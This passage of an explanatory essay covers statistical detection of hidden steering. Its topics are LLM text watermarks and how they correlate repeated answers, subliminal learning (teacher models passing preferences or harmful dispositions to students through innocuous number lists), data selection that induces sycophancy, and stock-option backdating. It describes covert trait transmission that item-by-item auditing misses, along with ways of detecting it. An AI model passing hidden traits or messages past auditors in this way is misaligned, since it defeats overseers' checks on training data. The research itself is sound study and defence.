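Once the key and the context are fixed, the decoder always writes the same word. But to someone who doesn't know the key, the word still follows the model's own probabilities. The setup is the same as in the game with the hidden bit. The decoder reaches the entropy ceiling, because all 1.5 bits of the next word's entropy are mutual information between the word and the key's numbers.

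If the model is certain of the next word, as in Aaronson's example of the token after "2+2=", there is nothing to select. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) prove a lower bound on the errors of any detector, which implies that nobody can watermark a deterministic model without changing what it writes.

(The proof that the decoder is unbiased treats the pseudorandom numbers as truly random. Real functions only approximate this, so with them the match is exact only in the idealised scheme.)

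### Recognising the text

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model. For each token, it recomputes the number ξ that the key assigned to that token in that context, then adds up the values of −ln(1 − ξ).

If somebody wrote the text without the key, each ξ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each term averages 1. In watermarked text, the chosen words tend to have high values of ξ. When a word with probability 1/4 is chosen, its ξ is distributed like the largest of four such random numbers, so its term averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. For "sunny" the average is 1 + 1/2. Weighting these averages by how often each word appears gives 1.79.

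If every choice were like this one, a hundred words would score about 179 with the watermark and 100 without it, and the unwatermarked score would have a standard deviation of about 10. The average watermarked text would need only twelve words to reach a threshold that unwatermarked text passes 1% of the time. Real text needs more words because many of them are almost completely predictable.

### One response at a time

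Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, introduced UWBench, a benchmark for watermarking schemes that preserve the model's distribution on average over keys. They compared the quality of text with and without each watermark by drawing one response to each of 1,000 prompts. They also included schemes that change the distribution. In the best known of these, the key splits the vocabulary into red and green lists, and the scheme makes the model more likely to choose green words.

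The table shows some of the results. BLEU measures how closely a translation resembles a human one, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the summaries. The detection rates are averages over three small models, on texts of around 500 tokens.

| Watermark | BLEU of translations | Perplexity of summaries | Texts detected, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
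| None | 20.17 | 6.39 | – |
| Red and green lists, large bonus | 17.94 | 8.37 | 96.6% |
| SynthID-Text | 20.41 | 6.37 | 97.3% |
| MCmark | 20.42 | 6.39 | 97.1% |
| EXP-Edit | 20.49 | 6.19 | 72.4% |
| ITS-Edit | 17.99 | 6.58 | 48.3% |

The red and green lists lowered BLEU scores by more than two points. SynthID-Text and MCmark, which preserve the distribution, did not measurably lower the scores and were slightly easier to detect than the lists. ITS-Edit also provably preserves the distribution, but its translations scored about as badly as those from the red and green lists. This may be because the proof averages over all possible keys and guarantees nothing about the particular key used in an experiment.

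Google's SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), selects words by a knockout tournament. It draws candidate words from the model's distribution, pairs them off, and uses the key to give each word a score of 0 or 1. The higher-scoring word in each pair wins, with ties broken at random, and the winners meet in the next round with new scores.

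This leaves the distribution unchanged because two different words have an equal chance of winning when averaged over keys, and a pair containing the same word twice can only produce that word. Matches between three words would change the distribution. If two of the three candidates were "sunny" and one was "wet", an unbiased draw would pick "sunny" two times in three, but because the two copies share a score, "sunny" would win only seven times in twelve.

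Dathathri and colleagues tested the scheme in Google's assistant, Gemini. They sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' feedback on about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality. Google then turned the watermark on in Gemini. By August 2026, Anthropic had announced a scheme based on SynthID for its model Claude.

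The technology blogger John Gruber objected to Anthropic's announcement, doubting that anyone could encode a detectable signal in word choice without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied that "the original document" was only ever a probability distribution over possible texts. A watermarked response usually differs from the one the model would have written with other random numbers, but two unwatermarked responses usually differ too, and the watermark doesn't make better or worse responses more likely.

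The data-processing inequality predicts this result, as long as users' reactions depend only on the response and on things independent of the key. Twenty million responses are a sensitive test of that prediction. The detector's verdict, however, does depend on the key, and UWBench's figures show the probability of an alarm rising from 1% to 97%. A single-episode match with the baseline therefore didn't rule out steering.

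### From one response to many

A watermark that preserves the distribution of each token can still distort a whole response. Some schemes compute their pseudorandom numbers from the preceding few tokens, so when those tokens recur, the decoder gets the same numbers and tends to make the same choice. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that this bias was clearly noticeable in responses to a request for a list of twenty films. SynthID-Text avoids it by using true randomness whenever a context has already occurred in the same response. The Gumbel-max watermarking in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, does the same.

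Researchers call a scheme *distortion-free* if, averaged over keys, it achieves the single-episode match. In an example from a survey by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a watermark might make an image model draw only dogs, all of excellent quality, and nobody would notice the problem from one picture. Such a scheme could still be distortion-free if the key determined the animal and dogs came up across keys as often as they would without the watermark, because each picture would then have exactly the right distribution.

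A watermarking scheme is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after any number of queries, each of which can depend on earlier answers. Someone with the key can still detect the watermark. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) notes that undetectable schemes are always distortion-free, and classes Aaronson's scheme and those of Kuditipudi and colleagues as detectable without the key.

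Zhao and colleagues report that no watermark can be undetectable to an observer with unlimited computing power, so any claim of undetectability must be limited to observers using efficient algorithms. The same limit applies to the auditor facing a dispatcher with a pseudorandom generator.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir designed the first undetectable scheme for language models. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes how the model generates text without a watermark until it has accumulated enough entropy, then uses that opening to seed the watermark for the rest of the response. If the opening contains 64 bits of surprise, two responses to the same prompt share it with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁴. Among a million responses, the chance that any two share a seed is below one in ten million. In 2024 the scheme still had not been tested experimentally, and slow generation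 seemed likely to make it impractical.

Kuditipudi and colleagues instead use a long list of random numbers as the key, and the model starts at a random place in the list for each response. Responses are close to independent as long as they rarely use the same stretch of the list. For 1,000 responses of 100 tokens each, the list must have far more than 100 million numbers, and a longer list makes checking a text slower.

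### Ten identical answers

A test with one response per prompt can't show how responses depend on each other. UWBench therefore includes another test, in which Wu and colleagues kept the key fixed and drew 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts. For each prompt they compared the average quality with and without the watermark, then averaged the absolute differences.

Two runs of the unwatermarked model differed by 0.12 points of BLEU. SynthID-Text differed from the unwatermarked model by 2.53 points, more than the 2.00 for the red and green lists with a large bonus. A fixed key makes translations a little better for some sentences and a little worse for others. These effects mostly cancel with one response to each of 1,000 prompts, but they can't cancel in a test that ignores their direction.

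Many applications depend on drawing several responses to one prompt. They might take a majority vote, for example, and treat close agreement as a sign that the answer is right. In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how watermarks affect this practice. They asked an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 600 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and drew ten short answers to each.

All ten answers were identical for 36% of the questions without a watermark and for 99.9% with vLLM's default watermark. The accuracy of the majority answer fell only from 57.1% to 54.7%, but agreement among the answers no longer helped predict whether the majority answer was correct. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen question with a correct majority answer shows more agreement than one with a wrong majority answer, counting ties as half. It fell from 83% to 50%, which is no better than guessing,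 because almost every comparison was a tie.

The accuracy of individual answers is a payoff that adds up across episodes, so coupling the answers can't change its average. Agreement and majority votes depend on the answers jointly. Guo and colleagues give a formula for how often two answers agree when they draw on the same random numbers at the deciding token. If independent answers agree with probability s, coupled ones agree with probability

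s + ρκ(1 − s)

where ρ is the chance that the two contexts coincide and κ the chance that both use the same key on them. For "sunny", "cloudy" and "wet", s is 0.375. With one key and the same context, ρ and κ are both 1 and the answers always agree. The variance of each answer's share of ten votes is then ten times as large, so the ten votes are worth one.

Short answers to the same prompt tend to be identical because every response starts with an empty context, so the decoder gets the same numbers and picks the same first token. The next token then has the same context, so it is the same too, and this continues through the response. Responses can differ only after some context recurs within a response, which rarely happens in a short answer.

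Making the responses begin differently doesn't solve the problem, because they later converge on the same tokens. Suppose a program asks for answers in a fixed format, with reasoning followed by a field labelled "answer". Ten responses may reason differently, but each prints the same few tokens just before its answer. vLLM computes its numbers from the last four tokens, so all ten use the same numbers at the answer, the one point that matters. Guo and colleagues call these shared stretches template funnels.

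The results fit this explanation. A vLLM setting that also guards against repeats of contexts overlapping the prompt restored the short answers completely, with 36% identical and an AUROC of 83%. When the model had to put its reasoning and answer into labelled fields, 91% of requests still returned ten identical responses, and the AUROC was 52%, compared with 85% without a watermark. Adding a random string to each prompt also helped only partly.

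In a more direct test, Guo and colleagues lengthened the template themselves. They used a watermark that looks back eight tokens, so a short template doesn't fill its context. With a one-token label before the answer, responses agreed 9% more than they would without the watermark. With labels of seven and ten tokens, long enough for fixed text to fill the context, they agreed 19% and 15% more. Agreement rose even with the one-token label because responses often state the answer in a stock phrase before the label.

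The problem also occurred with Ministral-3-8B, another open model, where the share of questions with ten identical short answers rose from 5% to 99.6%. SynthID-Text, a different decoder, also coupled trivia answers, though less severely. Dathathri and colleagues had acknowledged some loss of variety between responses. They could have removed it by also storing contexts from earlier responses, but they chose to protect one response at a time because stronger protection makes the watermark harder to detect.

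### An impossible match and an exact one

Like the earlier result on repeated keys, a theorem in UWBench seems to rule out any watermark passing the test with many responses. Under the theorem, no scheme can both be detectable and preserve the model's distribution when somebody repeats the same prompt under a fixed key.

The proof has two steps. If nearly every key left the distribution of responses exactly as it was, knowing the key wouldn't help anyone recognise the text. A detectable scheme must therefore have some keys that change the distribution. Now fix one of those keys and draw m independent responses. Let P be the distribution with that key and Q the model's own. Their overlap is

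BC(P, Q) = Σ √(P(a)Q(a))

which is below 1 whenever P and Q differ. For m independent responses, the overlap is BC(P, Q) to the power m, so it shrinks towards zero. The total variation distance is at least 1 minus the overlap, and it therefore approaches its maximum of 1.

For example, suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a fair coin, and the key lowers the probability of "yes" from 50% to 30%. The overlap for one response is 0.979. For 100 responses it is 0.12, so the distance is at least 0.88. For 200 responses the distance is at least 0.98.

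Guo and colleagues prove that their watermark, SOLO, gives any number of responses to one request exactly the joint distribution of independent, unwatermarked responses. Each response can also be detected with a single key. The method keeps a list of the contexts used so far in the request. When a response is the first to reach a context, the method adds that context to the list and uses the key. When another response reached the context first, the method uses true randomness. The decoder never uses the same numbers twice, so every choice in the request is equivalent to a fresh draw.

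The two theorems don't conflict, because they describe different distributions. UWBench's theorem fixes the key and looks at the responses that this particular key produces. SOLO's averages over all the keys that the company might have drawn. An identity from the game with the hidden bit connects them:

average over keys of D(responses given the key‖model) = D(responses‖model) + I(responses; key)

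The left side is the average evidence of a watermark available to someone who knows the key and the model's probabilities. The first term on the right is the part of that evidence that is visible even without the key. UWBench's theorem implies that the left side can't be zero for a detectable watermark. SOLO makes the first term on the right zero and leaves the mutual information positive.

In the weather example, suppose a user asks for two one-word forecasts in one request. The table gives the evidence in bits, where "one key, used once" means that the second forecast uses true randomness.

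| Method | With the key | Without the key | Mutual information with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same key and context for both | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One key, used once | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A separate key for each | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When both forecasts use the same numbers, they always agree, and their total correlation is the 1.5 bits visible without the key. Using the key only once removes that correlation but leaves one forecast unmarked. The table's results for separate keys, which seem better in every respect, are based on the detector having the right key for each response. In practice, it has to try every key. With ten keys, a score must be 3.09 standard deviations above average to keep false alarms at 1%, compared with 2.33 for one key.

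In experiments, matching the baseline exactly made the watermark harder to detect. On school mathematics problems with answers in labelled fields, Guo and colleagues detected 51.6% of Qwen's watermarked responses with a fixed key, at a 1% false-alarm rate. They detected 33.1% with ten separate keys and 28.6% with a shared list of four-token contexts. The rate with the shared list was low because responses to the same problem have so many phrases in common that only 53% of positions carried the mark.

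SOLO makes contexts less likely to coincide by using the last two tokens together with two picked from further back in the response. This raised the marked share to 68% and detection to 37.1%, without a measurable loss in the accuracy of votes or in how well agreement indicates correctness. Across 26 combinations of model and task, SOLO met Guo and colleagues' standard for these measures every time, while vLLM's default and SynthID-Text each met it once.

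In their earlier paper on repeated keys, Wu and colleagues measured the same trade-off in another way. They built a watermark with an adjustable strength and drew 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Weakening the watermark cut the average drift in BLEU from 1.24 to 0.86, close to the 0.77 between two unwatermarked runs. Gumbel-max, which is deterministic once the key is fixed, had a drift of 5.64. In a separate test of text generation, weakening the adjustable watermark by the same amount cut detection from 94.7% to 40.7%.

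SOLO's guarantee also holds only within a single request. The company uses the same key for the next one, so a user who asks for tomorrow's weather in a hundred separate requests gets the same first word each time. UWBench's theorem describes this situation. Dathathri and colleagues mention that a company could keep the list of used contexts permanently. The match would then hold across requests too, but fewer and fewer words could carry the watermark. For instance, every response begins with an empty context, so only one response could carry a mark on its first word.

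An unlimited supply of keys would avoid this, as Wu and colleagues say in the earlier paper, but a detector that had to try every key would eventually flag every text as watermarked. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme avoids this problem by taking its seeds from the random openings of the responses, where the detector can read them. However, each response must be long and varied enough to supply a seed, and watermarked text matches unwatermarked text only in the sense that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart.

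### What a watermark steers towards

A watermark optimises by the measures of optimisation power. In the weather example, a hundred marked words score about 179, and unmarked text scores that high with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Yudkowsky's measure therefore gives the average marked text about 34 bits. Watermarking raises the expected score by 79, even though it doesn't change the distribution of the text.

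The target is only a list of random numbers, but it is as legitimate as the list in the accomplice's sealed envelope, because the company drew the key before the model wrote anything. People also have practical reasons to care about the score. Teachers want to know whether students wrote their own essays, and Aaronson says that Anthropic apparently adopted its watermark to comply with European regulations. The same kind of selection can also hide a longer message, though the entropy of the text limits its length.

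However, this steering is narrow, because the key's numbers are random and unrelated to the subject of the text. Using them to choose words doesn't make a response more persuasive, more accurate or more favourable to the company. The dispatcher's friend was useful because the inspectors' positions affected the vans, whereas a watermark key affects an outcome only if somebody later uses it, or if the company reuses it and couples the responses.

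That coupling changes outcomes far more visibly than the watermark does, but it serves no goal. Nobody at vLLM wanted ten identical trivia answers, which make majority votes less accurate and help outsiders discover the watermark. The KL divergence still counts them, because it doesn't depend on how outcomes are ranked. If someone earned a bonus whenever ten answers agreed, the same coupling would look like skilled steering towards the bonus.

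If a system's episodes are correlated, they have a common cause, but an observer still has to find out whether that cause serves a purpose. With vLLM, the cause is a watermark key that the company used deliberately, and the correlation is a side effect of using the key too often.

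## Training data that look ordinary item by item

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a side effect they called subliminal learning, in which a language model can acquire a favourite animal by training on lists of numbers that never mention an animal. Unlike the identical trivia answers, this side effect has a clear direction. An auditor who reads the lists one at a time finds nothing wrong with any of them, but training on them together pushes a model towards a particular animal.

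Here an episode is one list, and the baseline is the distribution of lists that the same model writes without the preference. The outcome is how another model answers questions after training on thousands of lists.

### From numbers to a favourite animal

The standard experiment starts with two copies of one language model. One copy, the teacher, gets a system prompt (a standing instruction) such as "You love owls", and then continues short sequences of numbers. The experimenters discard any reply that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining replies and ask it for its favourite animal. A control student goes through the same training on numbers from a copy without the owl prompt, so any difference between the students comes from the teacher's preference rather than from training on numbers. Cloud and colleagues also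 found the effect when the teacher produced computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and when it had a harmful disposition instead of a favourite animal.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on open models, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of the models in the original. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies of up to ten numbers, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. The effect reappeared, and it could be very large. When they tried politicians instead of animals, the control student named Trump in about 0.06% of answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. But it was also uneven. Some students of elephant-, dog- and tiger-loving teachers named those animals *less* often than the controls did,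 and one model, Ministral-8B, hardly changed at all.

None of this contradicts the exact claim, because the teacher's lists have a different distribution from the control's. If the distributions were the same, training on the teacher's lists would have no effect, as Hadley and Gultepe note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

The data-processing inequality doesn't require the two distributions to differ by much, though. Going from 0.06% to 78% is a divergence of 7.6 bits in a single answer, so the data must diverge by at least 7.6 bits in total. Spread over 10,000 lists, that is less than a thousandth of a bit per list. The process doesn't have to be aimed at this result either. The teacher's prompt is about the teacher's own answers and doesn't mention students.

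### Why a small step leads towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, one small enough step of gradient descent on any text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem assumes the teacher and student started from the same weights.

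To see how this can happen, suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Raising a by 0.1 produces a teacher whose number output is also 0.1 higher. The student is a copy of the original model, trained only on the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so it closes the gap by raising a and b by 0.05 each. The student now matches the teacher's numbers and has gained half of the teacher's extra preference for owls.

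In general, let Δ be the change in weights that made the teacher, and J the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's is then about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, a gradient step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on its inner product with Δ:

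Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher. The length is zero only if the teacher's outputs on these prompts didn't change, to this approximation.

When a different base model, whose number output is b − a, is trained on the same numbers, it closes the gap by raising b and lowering a, so its preference for owls falls. In the formula, the student's own matrix replaces one of the two Js, so the result is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

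The theorem describes a single tiny training step, while real students take many. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have moved, but in the experiments a teacher with an owl prompt has exactly the student's weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests the many-step case in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student trained only on outputs unrelated to the digit labels, yet it averaged 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Its training steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. Their average angle to that direction was about 89.6 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular, so the bias mattered only because it persisted from step to step.

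### The same data, different students

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Later results are mostly consistent with this. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated instructions from a more skilled copy of the same model. In one setup, its accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student from a different model family scored 9.5% after the same kind of training, compared with 9.3% for its control.

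Tang, Anand and Paulo investigated which parts of being "the same model" matter for subliminal learning in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used small models whose developers had varied the initial weights and the order of the training data separately. They counted how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than every control did. Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of students above every control.

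| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is usually weak without one. These figures are medians over many training settings, though. The largest rise was 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, and 19 points between models with different architectures.

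Even with the right base model, the student's training matters. Most experimenters use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on whose size is called its "rank". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Their title is too strong, since Tang and colleagues did get the effect in a small Pythia model while training all its weights. But the preference can be fragile. One set of Qwen students in the LoRA paper named wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt they had trained with, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

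A data set's effect can differ from model to model. The same 10,000 lists could change one model's answers dramatically and leave another's unchanged, so an auditor who finds no change in one model learns little about how the data would affect another.

### What the numbers carry

An early proposal for how a list of numbers could pass on a teacher model's liking for cats was that particular numbers and animal names are entangled, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect survived without the entangled numbers. They traced it to a small share of tokens, called "divergence tokens", where teachers with different favourite animals would write different digits.

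In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation of what the student learns from the teacher's numbers. The teacher's prompt shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and training on its numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference. The explanation also covers prompted teachers, which the theorem does not, because the prompt acts much like a small change to the model. It may be incomplete, since Hadley and Gultepe, working with other models, found no such shift in the students of prompted teachers, although those students did acquire the preference.

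Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between animals and numbers is mostly accidental. If it depended on meaning (for example, linking cats to nine because of their "nine lives"), random noise in the weights should weaken it. But when they added noise to the model before copying it into teacher and student, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. So reading the lists for hidden allusions probably won't work, because there may be none.

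Cloud and colleagues reported that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal, which suggests that it lies in their order. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with an independent draw that matched only the teacher's overall frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A histogram would therefore catch much of the signal in Pythia models but miss most of it in OLMo models, just as counting heads toss by toss misses the agent who always reports an even total.

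### Reading items and testing the whole set

Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the numbers, and none of them identified the trait. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's. Given one list of each kind, it would correctly pick the teacher's 53% of the time, which they regard as no meaningful separation.

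That is fair for a single list but may not be for the whole data set. If the 53% reflects a real difference and the classifier's scores are roughly normally distributed, the average scores of the two sources are about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Averaging the scores over about 1,900 lists would then tell the two sources apart with a 1% error rate in each direction, and the student trains on 10,000 lists. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found differences at that scale. With 12,288 replies in each half of their data, the frequencies of characters in number lists differed from the control's by a total of 6 to 14 percentage points.

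The language model itself provides a much more sensitive test than either of these. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use the fact that a model's average loss on the teacher's lists equals the teacher's entropy plus the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the model's. Qwen's loss was 0.410 with the teacher's own prompt and 0.516 with its default prompt. The difference, about 0.11 nats or 0.15 bits, estimates the divergence between the teacher's data and the baseline. These figures must be averages per token, because a whole list of unpredictable numbers would have a loss far higher than half a nat.

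At that rate, somebody who had the model and knew the teacher's prompt would reach odds of 100 to 1 in about 43 tokens, or one or two lists. So a single list can contain plenty of evidence, but only for a reader with the right alternative in mind. (Not all of it concerns the animal. Gibberish prompts that never named the animal got the loss down to 0.452, which closes about 60% of the gap.)

An auditor who doesn't know the prompt can search for it. Hu and colleagues prove that, with enough unfiltered data, no system prompt fits the lists better than the one that produced them. Their method first fits an artificial prompt made of numbers instead of words, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. This method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. They also showed a language model examples of the lists and had it propose prompts over fifty rounds,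 with a score for each. That approach never named the animal in 20 runs.

The search also worked on data from Llama models whose students had barely changed under standard training. When Hu and colleagues trained those students differently, for instance by adjusting only the vectors that represent input tokens, the preference appeared. The data had contained the direction from the start, so the harmlessness of the first students did not show that the data were harmless. But when the teacher's preference came from a direct change to its activations instead of a prompt, only 22 of 108 runs identified the animal.

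Egan and colleagues' method lets an auditor look for a trait without guessing at prompts, if the auditor has several data sets from the same teacher. They train a copy of the base model on each data set and compare the changes in weights. The skills required vary between data sets, but a trait should push the weights the same way every time. They then pick out the direction in which the changes are large on average and vary little. Exaggerating that direction made the model bring up the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method always returns some direction, so somebody still has to check whether it represents a trait.

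In all of these experiments a biased model writes the data, whereas a technique called logit-linear selection picks from existing data. Hu and colleagues started with 740,000 ordinary pairs of answers from a public collection, each with the better answer marked. For each pair, they measured how much telling a small model to be extremely sycophantic increased its preference for the marked answer, and they kept 25,000 pairs with large increases. The selected pairs typically look unrelated to sycophancy, but training on them made models more sycophantic than training on a random selection did, including four models unrelated to the one used for scoring.

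Here somebody is steering only by choosing among pairs already in the collection. Compared with a random draw from the collection, the selection carries about 4.9 bits of information per pair, but an auditor couldn't detect any of it by checking whether each pair belongs there. The prompt search operates on the selection as a whole. One prompt it recovered for the sycophancy data contained a promise to avoid saying anything negative about people and only compliment them, followed by an unrelated complaint about carbs.

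## Real cases found only in the combined record

Picking from ordinary items can also be profitable outside a laboratory. American companies often give top executives stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. That price is usually the market price on the day of the grant, so a grant is worth more if the share price is low that day. In the 1990s and early 2000s, some companies backdated their grants, which means they waited to see how the share price moved and then recorded an earlier date when it had been lower.

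Each false date was an ordinary trading day, and a list of them could look haphazard. *The Perfect Payday* (Forelle and Bandler, 2006), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes eight grants to the chief executive of Comverse, a telecoms company, which fell in six different months. The directors had noticed that the dates were scattered, but management assured them there were valid reasons. Comverse later reviewed its grants and said it expected to restate its past results. Somebody had to compare the dates with the share prices to see anything wrong, much as an auditor of the market model has to combine the orders with the announced value.

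### Thousands of dates and their prices

In *Good Timing*, Yermack (1997) studied 620 stock option grants to the CEOs of large companies between 1992 and 1994. In the 50 trading days after a grant, the company's shares beat the market by more than 2% on average. Yermack concluded that CEOs were getting their options shortly before good news.

Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, collected 5,977 grants from 1992 to 2002 and looked most closely at 1,668 that did not fall on the same date each year. Adjusted for movements in the wider market, the share prices fell by about 3% in the 30 days before these grants and rose by about 4% in the 30 days after. The part of the return due to market-wide movements was also unusually low before the grants and unusually high after them. Executives' inside knowledge of their own company might explain the first result, but they are unlikely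 to be able to predict short-term movements in the whole market, so Lie suggested that companies had chosen at least some of the dates in hindsight.

To estimate how many, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, compared each share's return in the 20 trading days after a grant with its return in the 20 days before. If the date has nothing to do with the price, the later return should be the worse of the two about half the time. Suppose instead that companies manipulate a fraction p of grants, and that the later return is always better for those. The fraction q of grants with a worse later return is then half of 1 − p, which gives

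p = 1 − 2q

Across 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies from 1996 to 2005, this came to 13.6%. As a check, each grant was moved to a random date a few months away. The later return was then better only 48% of the time, so the assumption of an even split is if anything too cautious.

When 13.6% of grants are manipulated, the later return is better for 56.8% of grants instead of 50%. Each grant provides only 0.013 bits of evidence on average, so an observer who recorded only which return was better would need about 500 grants to reach odds of 100 to 1. The full sample contains about 80 times that many.

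### Six lowest days in a row

An observer who wants to accuse a particular executive can't pool thousands of grants, but can get more information from each grant by checking where its date ranks among the other days of the month.

In a month with 20 trading days, a random date falls on the lowest price one time in 20. About 2,000 of Heron and Lie's grants would have done so by luck, so one such grant means little. Two in a row have a probability of 1 in 400, which about 19 of the 7,774 companies would manage by chance if each made two grants. The probability of six in a row is

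(1/20)⁶ = 1/64,000,000

or about 26 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. Even if every one of those companies had made six grants at random, the chance of finding a single run like this among them would be about 1 in 8,000.

Forelle and Bandler made a similar calculation for real executives. They ranked each grant date against the roughly 252 trading days in its year by how much the shares rose over the next 20 trading days. The six grants to Jeffrey Rich, the head of Affiliated Computer Services, ranked first, first, second, second, third and fourth in their years. Of the 252⁶ possible lists of six ranks, 864 are at least as good as his at every position when both are sorted from best to worst. That gives odds of one in 296 billion, which the newspaper rounded to 300 billion. For four other executives, the published odds ranged from about one in nine million to one in 26 billion.

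Forelle and Bandler started from a list of companies whose shares had risen sharply after grants, so they didn't pick these people at random. Multiplying each published probability by 7,774, the number of companies in Heron and Lie's sample, is a generous correction for that search. Rich's odds are then still about one in 38 million, but the weakest published figure rises to about one in 1,200.

The more serious objection, from Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues, is that random dates may be the wrong baseline, because an honest company might prefer to grant options when it thinks its shares are undervalued. Rich called his dates "blind luck" and denied any backdating, while a spokeswoman for his company said that it had granted options when there was a natural dip in the price. An honest company can easily grant options after a dip, but repeatedly picking the bottom is much harder because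 nobody knows on the day that the price won't fall further.

An executive could also have settled for a slightly higher price. Heron and Lie suggest that some people disguised backdating by choosing the second-lowest price. If an executive picked at random among the five days with the lowest share prices each month, six grants in a row would all fall on such days. The probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 4,096, so about two of the 7,774 companies would show the same pattern innocently. It would be almost impossible to identify one such executive, but a few thousand of them would still be detectable in the pooled returns.

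### When the date has to come first

Before 29 August 2002, companies could wait months to report a grant. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, then began requiring them to report it within two business days. This is like making the inspectors toss their coin after the vans have committed to a road. A company that must report the grant date before the price rises can't choose that date because of the rise.

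Heron and Lie's estimates fell sharply. The table's last four rows cover only grants that were priced at the market and did not follow a yearly schedule, for which backdating was useful and possible.

| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| All grants, 1996–2005 | 13.6% |
| Within a day of the previous year's date | 0.9% |
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule | 10.0% |
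| After the rule, reported on time | 7.0% |
| After the rule, reported late | 19.9% |

The gap between the last two rows may partly reflect which companies chose to report late, since a company that intends to backdate has a reason to miss the deadline. But that choice can't explain why the overall share fell by more than half. Honestly waiting for a dip doesn't explain much of the pattern either. When grants were reported within one day, companies could still wait for a dip but had almost no room to backdate, and the estimated share among those grants was 0.3%.

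Even among grants reported exactly two days after their stated date, Heron and Lie estimated that companies had manipulated 11.8%. For this estimate, they compared returns over two days instead of twenty.

Many companies later moved to fixed yearly grant dates, which make backdating impossible. Schonlau and co-authors then found that share prices tended to fall before the scheduled grants and rise after them. They concluded that some chief executives were pushing the price down, for example by changing what their companies disclosed and when. The grant dates matched the published schedule exactly, but by their account these executives were now manipulating the share price instead of the dates.

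### One map out of a trillion

The options researchers had thousands of grants to compare, but someone who suspects that an electoral map was rigged usually has only that map. American states redraw their congressional districts every ten years. Whoever draws the lines can gerrymander them by packing the other party's voters into a few districts, where most of their votes are wasted.

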